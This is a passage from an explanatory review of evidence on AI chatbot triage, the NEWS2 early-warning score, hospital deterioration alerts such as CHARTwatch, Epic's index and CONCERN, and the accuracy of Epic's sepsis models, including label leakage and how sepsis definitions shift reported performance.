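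Some of those answers probably also included a question. When Hua and colleagues told ChatGPT-5.5 in May 2026, "I feel dizzy. What should I do?", it gave self-care advice, then a long list of reasons to call 911, and finally some good questions. A patient who reads to the end and answers them will get a better second reply, but a dizzy patient may not read that far. GPT-5.5 also helped build the cases and classified all the answers, so the 33.5% depends partly on that one model.

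More conversation helps only if the system uses the information it gains. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* gives reason to doubt that it does so in the emergency department.

In that 2026 paper, language models assigned an urgency level at five points during a conversation between a nurse and a patient. Information that came after the patient's opening complaint did not improve the models' performance.

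A chatbot also needs some sign that its first answer is doubtful, and its own stated confidence is a poor one. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested chatbots on messages that contained every fact needed to choose the right level. The chatbots reported high confidence in 95.6% of 1,665 ratings, including all 23 cases in which they under-triaged an emergency, so a rule that passes low-confidence cases to a person would have caught none of those 23.

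Messages that patients write themselves are usually less complete than vignettes. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested how well six models sorted 300 real inquiries from a medical website into four levels of urgency. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, with a macro-F1 of 0.475, ahead of GPT-4o-mini and small versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3, Mistral and DeepSeek-R1. Macro-F1 combines PPV and sensitivity for each level and averages the results, and a perfect score is 1.

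Even a perfect score on that test wouldn't rule out errors caused by facts the patient left out, because Zhou and Li told the people who set the correct labels to judge from the text alone. The patient with the sore calf who didn't mention the knee replacement would get the same label as anyone else with a sore calf.

### Same facts, different tone

Researchers can isolate the effect of wording by rewriting a message in another tone and checking whether the advice changes. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) did this and compared AI models with ten physicians. For each case, the models and physicians answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient should manage at home, whether they should come in, and whether to order something such as a test or referral. The study counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority view of three physicians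 who had read the original version.

One rewrite made the patient sound more emotional, mostly by adding words like "really" and "very". Another made the patient sound hesitant, with phrases like "I think" and "maybe". In one case, a woman whose arms hurt when she sneezes asks, "Should I be worried?!" The hesitant version ends, "I'm not sure if I should be worried?" Two other rewrites swapped or removed the patient's gender.

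On the original messages, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the physicians 90.5%. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10.1 points on the emotional rewrites. That drop probably overstates the effect of tone, because the researchers changed the tone only in Reddit posts and messages to cancer teams, while the baseline also includes exam questions and other structured cases. The physicians also did worse on the emotional messages, where their accuracy on whether to order a test or referral was 84.5%, compared with 92.1% at baseline.

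A second analysis is fairer. It compares each rewrite with the original of the same case, and keeps only cases in which the physicians' majority answer stayed the same. Averaged over all four rewrites, including the two that changed gender, the models' accuracy changed as follows:

| Model | Released | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | September 2024 | −13.0 |
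| Llama-3.3-70B | December 2024 | −3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | January 2025 | −14.2 |
| MedGemma-27B | 2025 | −1.3 |

The physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, but we can learn little about them from this because the researchers had selected the cases in which physicians did not change their minds. The models' losses are more informative, and are small for three of the models and large for Qwen and DeepSeek. MedGemma lost the least but started with the lowest accuracy, 74.2%. GPT-4o wrote all the rewrites, and even an unchanged majority answer doesn't prove that a rewrite preserved the medical meaning. For example, "I think my chest hurts" is arguably weaker evidence of chest pain than "my chest hurts".

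The direction of the error differs between studies. Gourabathina and colleagues found that models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and that rewriting the messages often made this worse. An earlier MIT study found the reverse. Its researchers added typos, extra white space and uncertain, dramatic or informal language to patient messages, as MIT News reported in 2025. Four models, including GPT-4, became 7% to 9% more likely to advise patients to manage on their own, according to Medical Economics. A clinic therefore can't correct for tone by raising or lowering every rating by a fixed amount. Small differences in wording can also matter in actual use. In a trial with members of the public, GPT-4o suggested a migraine and rest in a dark room to a volunteer who described a dangerous headache as "terrible", as Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*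 reports.

A good triager should take the patient's manner into account when judging symptoms, because an anxious patient may exaggerate and a stoical one may play things down. *BayesBench* (2026) tests whether models do this by describing the same condition in different styles over several messages. The models could often identify a patient's style but did not reliably use it to correct their urgency ratings, even when the researchers included the model's own guess about the style in the question.

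Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with physicians on newer models, though researchers have tested some of them on triage without varying the tone. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a study of questions about breathing problems, found that ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4 of 50 high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. ChatGPT-5.5's 8% is much lower than the 52% from the ChatGPT Health test, but the cases and scoring differed, so the gap doesn't measure how much the models have improved.

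## How well do scores built on vital signs find patients who are getting worse?

A score built on vital signs does not depend on how patients word their requests, so it avoids the problems with tone and length that affect message triage. But the meaning of a reading, such as a pulse of 118, can still depend on facts that no monitor measures. The National Early Warning Score is a good example for studying how much those facts matter, because its rules are public and NHS England requires the current version, NEWS2, in acute hospitals and ambulance services.

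A nurse takes six measurements and notes whether the patient is on extra oxygen. A chart from the Royal College of Physicians assigns points to each result, and the total ranges from 0 to 20.

| Measurement | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | 8 or fewer; 25 or more |
| Oxygen saturation, standard scale | 96% or more | 94–95% | 92–93% | 91% or less |
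| Oxygen saturation, scale for a target of 88–92% | 88–92%; anything higher on room air | 86–87%; 93–94% on oxygen | 84–85%; 95–96% on oxygen | 83% or less; 97% or more on oxygen |
| Extra oxygen | No | | Yes | |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | 90 or less; 220 or more |
| Pulse per minute | 51–90 | 41–50; 91–110 | 111–130 | 40 or less; 131 or more |
| Alertness | Alert | | | Newly confused, or not fully awake |
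| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0; 38.1–39.0 | 39.1 or more | 35.0 or less |

A patient with a total score of 0 can wait 12 hours for the next check, and a patient with 1 to 4 needs one within four to six hours. A patient with 5 or 6 needs an urgent review by a clinician and hourly checks. At 7 or more, the patient needs an emergency assessment and continuous monitoring. A patient who scores 3 on any single measurement also needs an urgent review, even if the other measurements are normal.

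### One oxygen reading, two scores

Suppose a man on a ward is breathing room air, his oxygen saturation is 90%, and his other measurements are normal. On the standard scale, his saturation alone scores 3, so a clinician should review him urgently. But some people with chronic lung disease retain carbon dioxide, and too much oxygen can make them worse, so their doctors aim for a saturation of 88 to 92%. If he is one of them, his 90% is on target, so he scores 0 and his next check can wait 12 hours.

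Once he is on oxygen, the standard scale can instead give him a lower score than the scale for a target of 88 to 92%. At a saturation of 97%, he scores 2 on the standard scale, just for being on oxygen. He scores 5 on the other scale, which calls for an urgent review because he may be getting too much oxygen.

A clinician has to decide which scale applies and record it, because the vital signs don't show which one to use. Software that adds up the points depends on that entry. Without it, staff will get needless alerts when this man is at his target and may get none when he is on too much oxygen. If someone wrongly chooses the lower target for a patient with pneumonia and no chronic lung disease, a saturation of 90% scores no points, and an emergency can look like a normal reading.

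The Royal College of Physicians added the second scale in 2017, in NEWS2. Scott, Jackson and colleagues (2026) report in *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)* that several studies since then have found no evidence that NEWS2 is better than the original. The second scale may still help the minority of patients it applies to, because an overall average could easily hide a benefit to them.

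### What the total leaves out

NEWS2 uses a patient's medical history only in the choice of oxygen scale. The score leaves out age, frailty and laboratory results, as Joshi, Wood and colleagues (2026) point out in *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*. It also leaves out diagnoses and recent treatment. The woman who had chemotherapy ten days ago has a temperature of 100.6°F (38.1°C), which scores 1 point. If her other signs are normal, her next check is due in four to six hours, so hospitals need a separate rule for fever after chemotherapy.

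The score also ignores what is normal for the patient. Joshi and colleagues describe people whose breathing rate is always high and who keep triggering alerts without getting any worse. The score can also miss patients who are getting worse. A man whose systolic pressure normally runs at 170 may be in trouble if it drops to 115, but a reading of 115 adds no points.

The scores also leave out any agreed limit on treatment. A dying patient who has chosen comfort care can score 9, and the rules then require staff to call an emergency team that the patient doesn't want. Staff often respond by no longer scoring these patients.

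NEWS2 does not record whether patients depend on others for daily care, and one study gives some idea of how much that can matter. Lo Conte, Fruscoloni and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Validation of a NEWS2-Enhanced Multivariable Prediction Model for Clinical Deterioration*, followed 2,108 admissions to general medicine in Siena, Italy. Among patients who arrived with a NEWS2 of 4 or less, 9.1% of those who could mostly look after themselves later reached 7 or more, compared with 27% of those who depended on others for things like washing and eating. Their death rates were 5% and 12.1% respectively. Dependent patients tended to arrive with higher scores, so differences within the 0 to 4 range probably explain some of the gap. NEWS2 was still the strongest predictor in the combined model.

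### How many transfers to intensive care did it flag?

Torvik, Nymo and colleagues (2025), in *Unplanned transfers from wards to intensive care units*, reviewed a year of records at a 200-bed Norwegian hospital that used the original NEWS. In 264 unplanned transfers to a higher level of care, the patient had at least one complete score from the previous 24 hours. The score had reached 5 in 62% of these transfers and 7 in 46%.

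The misses were concentrated in certain conditions:

| Reason for the transfer | Transfers | Score of 5 or more in the 24 hours before |
|---|---|---|
| Respiratory failure | 75 | 64 (85%) |
| Sepsis | 41 | 34 (83%) |
| Abnormal heart rhythm | 25 | 12 (48%) |
| Internal bleeding | 19 | 6 (32%) |
| Kidney or electrolyte disorder | 17 | 4 (24%) |
| Heart attack or threatened heart attack | 15 | 2 (13%) |

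This pattern makes medical sense. Failing lungs and severe infection quickly change breathing, oxygen levels and temperature. But dangerous potassium levels show up in a blood test, a heart attack shows up in a blood test or heart tracing, and the body can hold blood pressure steady through a good deal of bleeding. A lower threshold would not catch many of the missed patients, because their median score was only 2 or 3. Even so, 19% of them died within 30 days.

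Staff often learned little new even from a high score. Torvik and colleagues looked for patients whose score had newly risen to 5 or more, since a warning is most likely to help them. These patients made up at most 31% of the transfers. The other flagged patients had already scored high on earlier days.

The hospital had to do a great many reviews to get these warnings. In a later year, 12,212 readings reached 5 or more, about 75 for every transfer the score had flagged in the year of the main study. Many of those readings came from the same people, so the ratio is nearer 13 to 1 when counted by admission, with 2,077 of 11,310 admissions having at least one such score. The share of readings at 5 or more ranged from 4% on the ward for orthopedic and ear, nose and throat surgery to 25% on the ward for lung disease, cancer and blood disorders, so the same threshold produces very different workloads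 across wards.

The 62% may understate how useful the score is. If a high score led staff to treat a patient early enough to avoid a transfer, that success is missing from the data. Also, most of the transfers were to an intermediate unit. The score had flagged 78% of the 37 patients who went straight to the main intensive care unit.

### Do patients do better when hospitals use it?

Scott and colleagues found 20 studies that compared care with and without NEWS or NEWS2. In the 11 with usable figures on deaths, the pooled odds of dying were 21% lower with the score (odds ratio 0.79, 95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.94).

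That estimate is weaker than it looks. Seventeen of the 20 studies compared a hospital before and after it adopted the score, with no comparison group, so they can't separate the score's effect from other improvements. Many also compared different seasons. When Scott and colleagues dropped results published only as conference abstracts, the odds ratio moved to 0.91, with an interval of 0.78 to 1.07, which is consistent with no effect. The one randomized trial, with 69,656 patients in Belgium, found no difference in unexpected deaths. A British study covering 13 million patients compared hospitals using NEWS with hospitals using other warning scores and found an odds ratio for death of 1.00. The earlier reviews and trials that Torvik and colleagues cite also found no clear benefit from early-warning scores.

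None of the 20 studies reported harm. Scott and colleagues suspect that part of the problem is what happens after the warning. They cite other research showing that staff often don't follow the escalation rules, for reasons including fear, hierarchy and low confidence. In their own analysis, deaths fell more where hospitals introduced NEWS as part of a package, which often included a protocol for calling a rapid response team (critical care staff who come to the ward).

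### CHARTwatch in Toronto

CHARTwatch, built at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, uses much more information than scores based on vital signs. It draws on more than 100 variables from the patient's record to predict which patients on the general medicine wards will die or need intensive care, according to CMAJ Podcasts. Canadian Healthcare Technology (2024) reports that senior staff assess patients after a high-risk alert, and that nurses use the risk level to plan monitoring and assign patients to staff.

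Verma, Stukel and colleagues (2024) compared the 19 months after the launch in November 2020 with the 43 months before it. Deaths among general medicine admissions, excluding patients in palliative care, fell from 2.1% to 1.6%. After adjustment, the risk was 26% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to no change. Among patients who set off at least one alert, deaths fell from 10.3% to 7.1%. No alerts went out in the earlier period, so the team calculated which patients would have set one off.

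The pandemic began near the end of the earlier period and ran through the later one. The researchers excluded patients with COVID-19 or influenza, but that doesn't account for every change in who came to hospital and how staff worked. The number of patients who became high-risk fell from about 39 a month to 25, based on figures in Unity Health Toronto's *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024). Early treatment may have kept some patients from becoming high-risk, but the hospital may also have had fewer or healthier patients.

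Verma and colleagues also checked the heart, lung and kidney units, which had no alerts, to see whether deaths were falling without the system. Deaths there fell from 2.1% to 1.9%. Relative to that change, deaths in general medicine fell by 21%, with an interval from 50% lower to 24% higher. This best-controlled estimate suggests a benefit but is also consistent with no benefit. The SGEM (2024), a podcast that reviews emergency medicine research, adds that reclassifying seven patients would have been enough to make the main before-and-after result non-significant. It also reports that four of the study's authors co-invented CHARTwatch and may gain a stake in the company that acquired it.

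### An alert that calls the rapid response team

Epic sells a Deterioration Index that combines 31 items, including vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age, into a score from 0 to 100. The score updates every 15 minutes. At RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey hospital system, the software sends a notification to the rapid response team's phones when a patient's score passes 60, so nobody on the ward has to notice the score or decide to call.

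Thomas Nahass and colleagues evaluated the change in *NEJM AI* in July 2026, using 23,132 high-risk patients in 11 hospitals. The death rate in this group fell from 23.1% before the rollout to 18.6% after, according to RWJBarnabas Health (2026). The share of high-risk stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, while transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. The odds of death fell by 24% before adjusting for patients' risk and by 18% after adjusting, so the later patients seem to have been somewhat less sick to begin with.

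The health system also trained its staff, and it was finishing a move to Epic's record software at about the same time. AONL's *RWJBarnabus reduces patient mortality by 20%* notes that it added a sepsis alert and began formal reviews of patient deaths too. The extra calls probably don't explain the whole drop in deaths. An 18% drop in the odds of death means about 3.3 fewer deaths per 100 high-risk patients, and about 12 more patients per 100 had a call. If those calls explained the whole drop, more than one in four of them saved a life, which is hard to believe. Faster calls for patients who would have had one anyway may have helped, as may the training and the other changes. The researchers credit the combination, and the senior author, Stephen O'Mahony, attributed the benefit to "the partnership around the algorithm".

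The alert rule also uses context that the score may lack. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the software sends no notification if the patient is in comfort care, is already getting intensive care, or has had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours. With NEWS2, staff must make those exceptions themselves.

### CONCERN and the worried nurse

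A nurse who thinks a patient looks wrong may check on him more often than the schedule requires, or type a comment next to a reading. CONCERN, a system tested in two American health systems, looks for such patterns in what nurses chart and when they chart it, then labels each patient green, yellow or red. Its designers argue in *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* that a nurse's concern is a valid reason to act before the vital signs change. They add that other staff rarely see the comments in which nurses record that concern.

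Relying on the nurse's knowledge is a clever way to make up for missing context. The software doesn't need data showing that the patient is on chemotherapy or normally has high blood pressure if the nurse knows and acts on it.

CONCERN also has the strongest test of the three systems. Researchers randomly assigned 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, to use it or continue usual care. In the CONCERN units, 0.55% of patients died in the hospital, compared with 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients, according to NEJM Journal Watch. After adjustment, the risk of death was 36% lower with CONCERN and stays were 11% shorter, Liu reports in a summary of the trial. Both groups were studied over the same period, so a pandemic or a new hospital policy can't easily explain the difference.

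The adjusted risk of an unplanned transfer to intensive care was 25% higher in the CONCERN units. Because these units also had fewer deaths, the increase more likely means that staff moved patients who needed intensive care and would otherwise have stayed on the ward than that more patients got worse. However, staff knew which units had the system, and it may have changed how they charted and talked to one another as well as which patients they worried about.

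The method depends on nurses having time to make extra checks when a patient worries them. On a short-staffed ward they may skip those checks, and their patients could then look safer than they are.

### Better prediction, richer inputs or a faster response?

All three systems were introduced alongside a new way of responding. Kosmidis, Vlachopoulos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* that such studies test the model together with the workflow around it, and note that several of the controlled estimates in this field are null or imprecise.

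Better prediction is the least convincing explanation for the New Jersey result. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 hospital stays. Epic's index was one of the worst, with an AUROC of 0.808, behind the original NEWS at 0.831. eCART did best at 0.895, but at least one author is affiliated with AgileMD, the company that sells it. If deaths fell because of an alert built on Epic's index, that alert used a score that ranks patients slightly less accurately than NEWS, which staff can calculate on paper.

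Stanford used the same index with a threshold of 65. At that level it caught only about 20% of the patients who went on to need more care, and only about 20% of its alerts were right. Each alert prompted the patient's nurse and doctor to meet and go through a checklist. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) compared patients just above the threshold with patients just below it. A patient who scores 65.5 is about as sick as one who scores 64.5, so a difference in their outcomes should come from the alert and the meeting. The combined rate of rapid response calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests was 10.4 percentage points lower with the alert. However, a bedside meeting can make a rapid response call unnecessary, so some of that drop may come from meetings replacing calls. In New Jersey, the treatment included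 more rapid response calls.

Adding other patient data to vital signs seems to improve the predictions. Joshi and colleagues built a model that also uses laboratory results, frailty and 12-hour trends. At its red-alert level, the model had a PPV of 60%, compared with 16% for a NEWS2 of 7 or more. They chose that level to limit false alarms, so a stricter threshold may explain part of the difference. They have not tested whether using the model improves patients' outcomes. They also had to leave out diagnoses and other illnesses, because during a hospital stay these are often recorded only in free-text notes.

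CONCERN is the best evidence that a new input can save lives, but its trial compared the system with usual care, so it doesn't show whether the same colored display based on NEWS2 would have done as well. Separating the effect of the input from the effect of the response would require giving two groups of wards the same response team and alerts from different scores, which none of these studies did.

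Kaiser Permanente Northern California instead adds the missing context after its deterioration alert goes off. Specially trained nurses at a regional center read the patient's record and contact the hospital's rapid response team only if they think someone should go to the bedside. Within 30 days of an alert, 15.8% of patients died with the system in place and 20.4% without it, according to Kaiser Permanente. The hospitals adopted the system in stages between 2016 and 2019, so this result also applies to the whole system, including the nurses.

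## How much do sepsis alerts add to what clinicians already suspect?

Sepsis alerts can use laboratory results, diagnoses and medicines, which seem to provide the context that a portal message or a set of vital signs lacks. The record also shows how staff have already acted on their suspicions. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders blood cultures to look for bacteria, a lactate test (a high level can mean that the organs aren't getting enough oxygen), antibiotics and often fluids. If a model uses these orders as inputs, its score may rise because the doctor suspects sepsis, and the alert then repeats what she already thinks.

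CONCERN, which tracks how often nurses check on patients, also relies on staff behavior. But it alerts colleagues to a nurse's worry that they may not know about, whereas a sepsis alert set off by an order for cultures can go back to the doctor who placed the order.

### How orders can make a model look accurate

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) covers 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis stays, clinicians had ordered cultures, lactate, antibiotics or fluids before the patient met the official criteria for sepsis. A rule that flagged every patient with one of these orders would therefore catch 85% of the sepsis cases before their official onset. It would have high sensitivity and a positive lead time, but doctors would learn nothing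 new from it.

Researchers call this problem label leakage, because information about the answer leaks into the inputs. The usual test of a sepsis model doesn't reveal it, since any score from before the official onset counts as an early warning. Kamran and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test that used only scores from before the first of these orders.

Studies can also miss the patients an alert could help most. No single test confirms sepsis, so researchers often search records for failing organs combined with cultures and antibiotics. Under that definition, a patient with sepsis whom nobody suspected or treated doesn't count as a case, and an alert for her counts as a false alarm.

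### Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 several times an hour, and its inputs include antibiotics.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%. The model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare. At the hospital's threshold score of 6, the model alerted on 18% of all stays and missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Of the stays with alerts, 12% involved sepsis.

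Most of the 843 sepsis patients the model flagged were already getting treatment on time, and only 183 had not received antibiotics by three hours after onset. The hospital would have had to review 38 flagged stays to find each of those 183. Healthcare Innovation reports that 60% of the patients the model missed also got timely antibiotics, which leaves about 680 who got neither an alert nor prompt treatment. So the model flagged about one in five of the patients clinicians treated late, compared with two in five of those they treated on time.

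Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, quotes Epic's reply that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that doctors and ward nurses would need a higher one. This doesn't answer the criticism, because raising the threshold would make the model miss even more cases and would leave its AUROC unchanged. Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed, which is a fair point if staff can cope with the other alerts.

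When a later study found that the model's alerts came late, Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that the study used a higher threshold than most Epic customers do. Epic's reply to each study may be right. But a hospital has to choose a threshold for each group of staff, and with an AUROC of 0.63 it can't find one that gives both early warnings and few false alarms.

Epic and the University of Michigan defined sepsis differently, which explains part of the gap between their figures. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the Michigan team accepts that Epic's analysis is not wrong, but objects to Epic's use of billing codes to identify sepsis. Epic also set the onset of sepsis as the time when clinicians intervened, and a model trained that way learns to predict when doctors will act.

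Kamran and colleagues then measured how far the model's accuracy depended on timing:

| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUROC of 0.47 is no better than guessing. The AUROC was 0.61 for scores from before the first fluid order, but 0.53 for scores from before the first blood culture, which doctors may order when they strongly suspect sepsis. Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, suspects that some of the model's data encode doctors' suspicion, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*.

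The orders probably explain only part of the drop. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without orders, and its AUROC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51. Predicting sepsis earlier is harder for any model because the record contains less data at that point. The method may also have lowered the results, because it used each patient's highest score from the period being counted. That period was short for sepsis patients who got antibiotics soon after arriving, so they had fewer chances of a high score. Still, the AUROC of Epic's model fell by more, 0.15 compared with 0.09 for the simple model.

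Epic responded to this study in Becker's Hospital Review by saying that other organizations had used the same model in practice and published good results. One had found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis. In another result, patients got antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner, with no increase in antibiotic use.

Researchers at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, randomly assigned emergency patients to care with or without the alerts. Clinicians received alerts for 285 of the 598 patients analyzed, and the software silenced the alerts for the other 313, according to ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*. MetroHealth reports that patients in the alert group got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of the hospital.

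This result and Kamran's can both be true. A doctor who suspects sepsis may have ten other patients, and the MetroHealth alerts also went to pharmacists. Reminding the doctor and the pharmacist can get the drug to the bedside sooner, even if neither learns anything new. But a hospital might get much of that benefit from an automatic reminder attached to the culture order, without any prediction.

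The 44% figure is weaker. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) point out that it comes from a before-and-after study that used billing codes to find sepsis patients. If the alerts led staff to notice and record more mild cases, the death rate among recorded cases would fall even if the alerts prevented no deaths.

Harris Health, the public hospital system in Houston, ran the same model in two county emergency departments throughout 2023. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, analyzed 145,885 visits. They counted an alert as correct if sepsis followed within six hours, which gave a sensitivity of 14.7% and a PPV of 7.6%. Including the 1,703 sepsis patients whose alerts came at some other time would lower the sensitivity to about 10%. The PPV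 rises to 31% if an alert counts as correct whenever the patient had sepsis at any point in the stay, but half of the alerts for sepsis patients came after onset, too late to serve as warnings, and the median lead time was 0 minutes.

Some of that delay may come from the display, because the pop-up appeared only when a clinician opened the chart of a patient whose score had reached 6. Until then, a high score could go unseen. The Hospitalist describes results from another hospital that were similar to the Houston study's. In many cases, the alert came after clinicians had started ordering antibiotics.

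### What changed in version 2?

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. STAT obtained company documents and reported in *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* that Epic now recommended training the model on each hospital's own data. Epic also adopted a more common definition of sepsis onset and made the model rely less on antibiotic orders. The inputs still include medicines given and procedures, as Dutta and colleagues note, so its predictions can still partly reflect what staff have done.

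In August 2025, more than 100 organizations were still using version 1 of Epic's sepsis model, while 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using version 2. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports on a review that pooled outside tests of the sepsis model and found an average AUROC of 0.65. Epic replied that most of the studies covered its first-generation models. That is a good defense of version 2, but the finding is still relevant to hospitals running version 1.

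*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which Epic cited in that reply, is the main test of version 2. It covered 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays in four health systems, each of which had tuned the model to its own past patients. To compare the sites, the researchers set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

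| | Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, scores before sepsis onset | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC, scores before clinicians recognized sepsis | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold score for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median lead time before onset, in hours | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
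| Median lead time before clinicians, in hours | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

Version 2 outperformed version 1 at every site. Version 1, which ran silently on the same patients, had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and PPVs of 7% to 14%.

The second row of the table matters most here. Wong and colleagues took the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture as the sign that clinicians had recognized sepsis, and counted only the scores from before it. The AUROC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03. At Michigan, version 2 held at 0.80, while version 1 had dropped to 0.47 in a similar test. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the two studies defined sepsis differently and the newer one included emergency patients who went home. But version 2's predictions clearly reflect more than clinicians' orders.

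The lead times are less informative than they look, because they cover only the patients the model flagged in time. They are also calculated as if a clinician first suspected sepsis when she placed her first order, but she may have been watching the patient closely for an hour by then.

Another difficulty is that clinicians could see the alerts during the study. An alert might have led a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which would have helped the patient meet the definition of sepsis and made the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues reply that sepsis rates stayed in line with earlier years and that all four systems had already been using version 1 alerts. This makes a large distortion less likely but doesn't rule out a small one.

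False alarms remain common. At the chosen thresholds, at least three-quarters of the flagged patients did not develop sepsis. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case that would begin within 12 hours. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found much weaker performance when they judged every score separately.

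The sites also differ too much for one hospital to borrow another's settings. Catching 60% of cases required a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. The model did better where more of the cases began in the emergency department, and worse at the two sites made up only of large referral hospitals, which treat more complicated patients. Version 1 had a similar weakness. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that, in a study of nine hospitals, it did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. Clinicians would often most like help with these patients, because their long-term illnesses can produce the same abnormal results as sepsis.

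### Sepsis in the first hour

The 60% in that study leaves out some patients. Epic advises hospitals to discard scores from the first hour of a visit if the patient has no complete blood count yet (a routine test that counts red cells, white cells and platelets), because it found that those scores vary too much. Wong and colleagues followed this advice, so they had no valid score for patients who met the sepsis criteria in the first hour without a blood count, and had to exclude them.

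This removed between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. In practice, a hospital gets no usable warning for these patients. If they count as missed, the model's sensitivity falls well below 60%:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases excluded | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Sensitivity with these counted as missed | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

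Discarding unreliable scores is sensible, and some of these patients are probably so ill on arrival that nobody needs an alert. But the rule makes the system depend on how quickly staff draw blood and the laboratory reports the result. If the woman who had chemotherapy ten days ago goes to an emergency department with her mild fever, the software will discard her scores during the first hour until her blood count comes back, whereas a nurse who asks about recent treatment can learn of the danger in a minute.

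### How the definition of sepsis changes the result

Dutta and colleagues tested version 2 on 198,494 visits and stays at Mass General Brigham in 2024, after training it on the health system's own patients. Clinicians could not see the scores, so the alerts could not have influenced the orders. The researchers then applied three definitions of sepsis to the same patients.

Sepsis-3, the definition used to train the model, is common in research. It requires suspected infection, shown by cultures and antibiotics, together with worsening organ function. SEP-1 comes from Medicare's rules for reporting hospital quality and combines organ failure with signs of inflammation such as fever and a fast pulse. The Adult Sepsis Event, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses to track sepsis, requires a longer course of antibiotics and has stricter criteria for infection.

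| Definition | Sepsis cases | AUROC | PPV | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

The PPVs and lead times are for thresholds that balance missed cases against false alarms. SEP-1 gives the best AUROC but a much lower PPV than Sepsis-3, mainly because fewer than half as many cases meet its definition. A vendor could truthfully advertise an AUROC of 0.94 or a PPV of 11.4% for this model, but the two figures come from different definitions of sepsis. A hospital comparing two products therefore needs to know which definition each vendor used.

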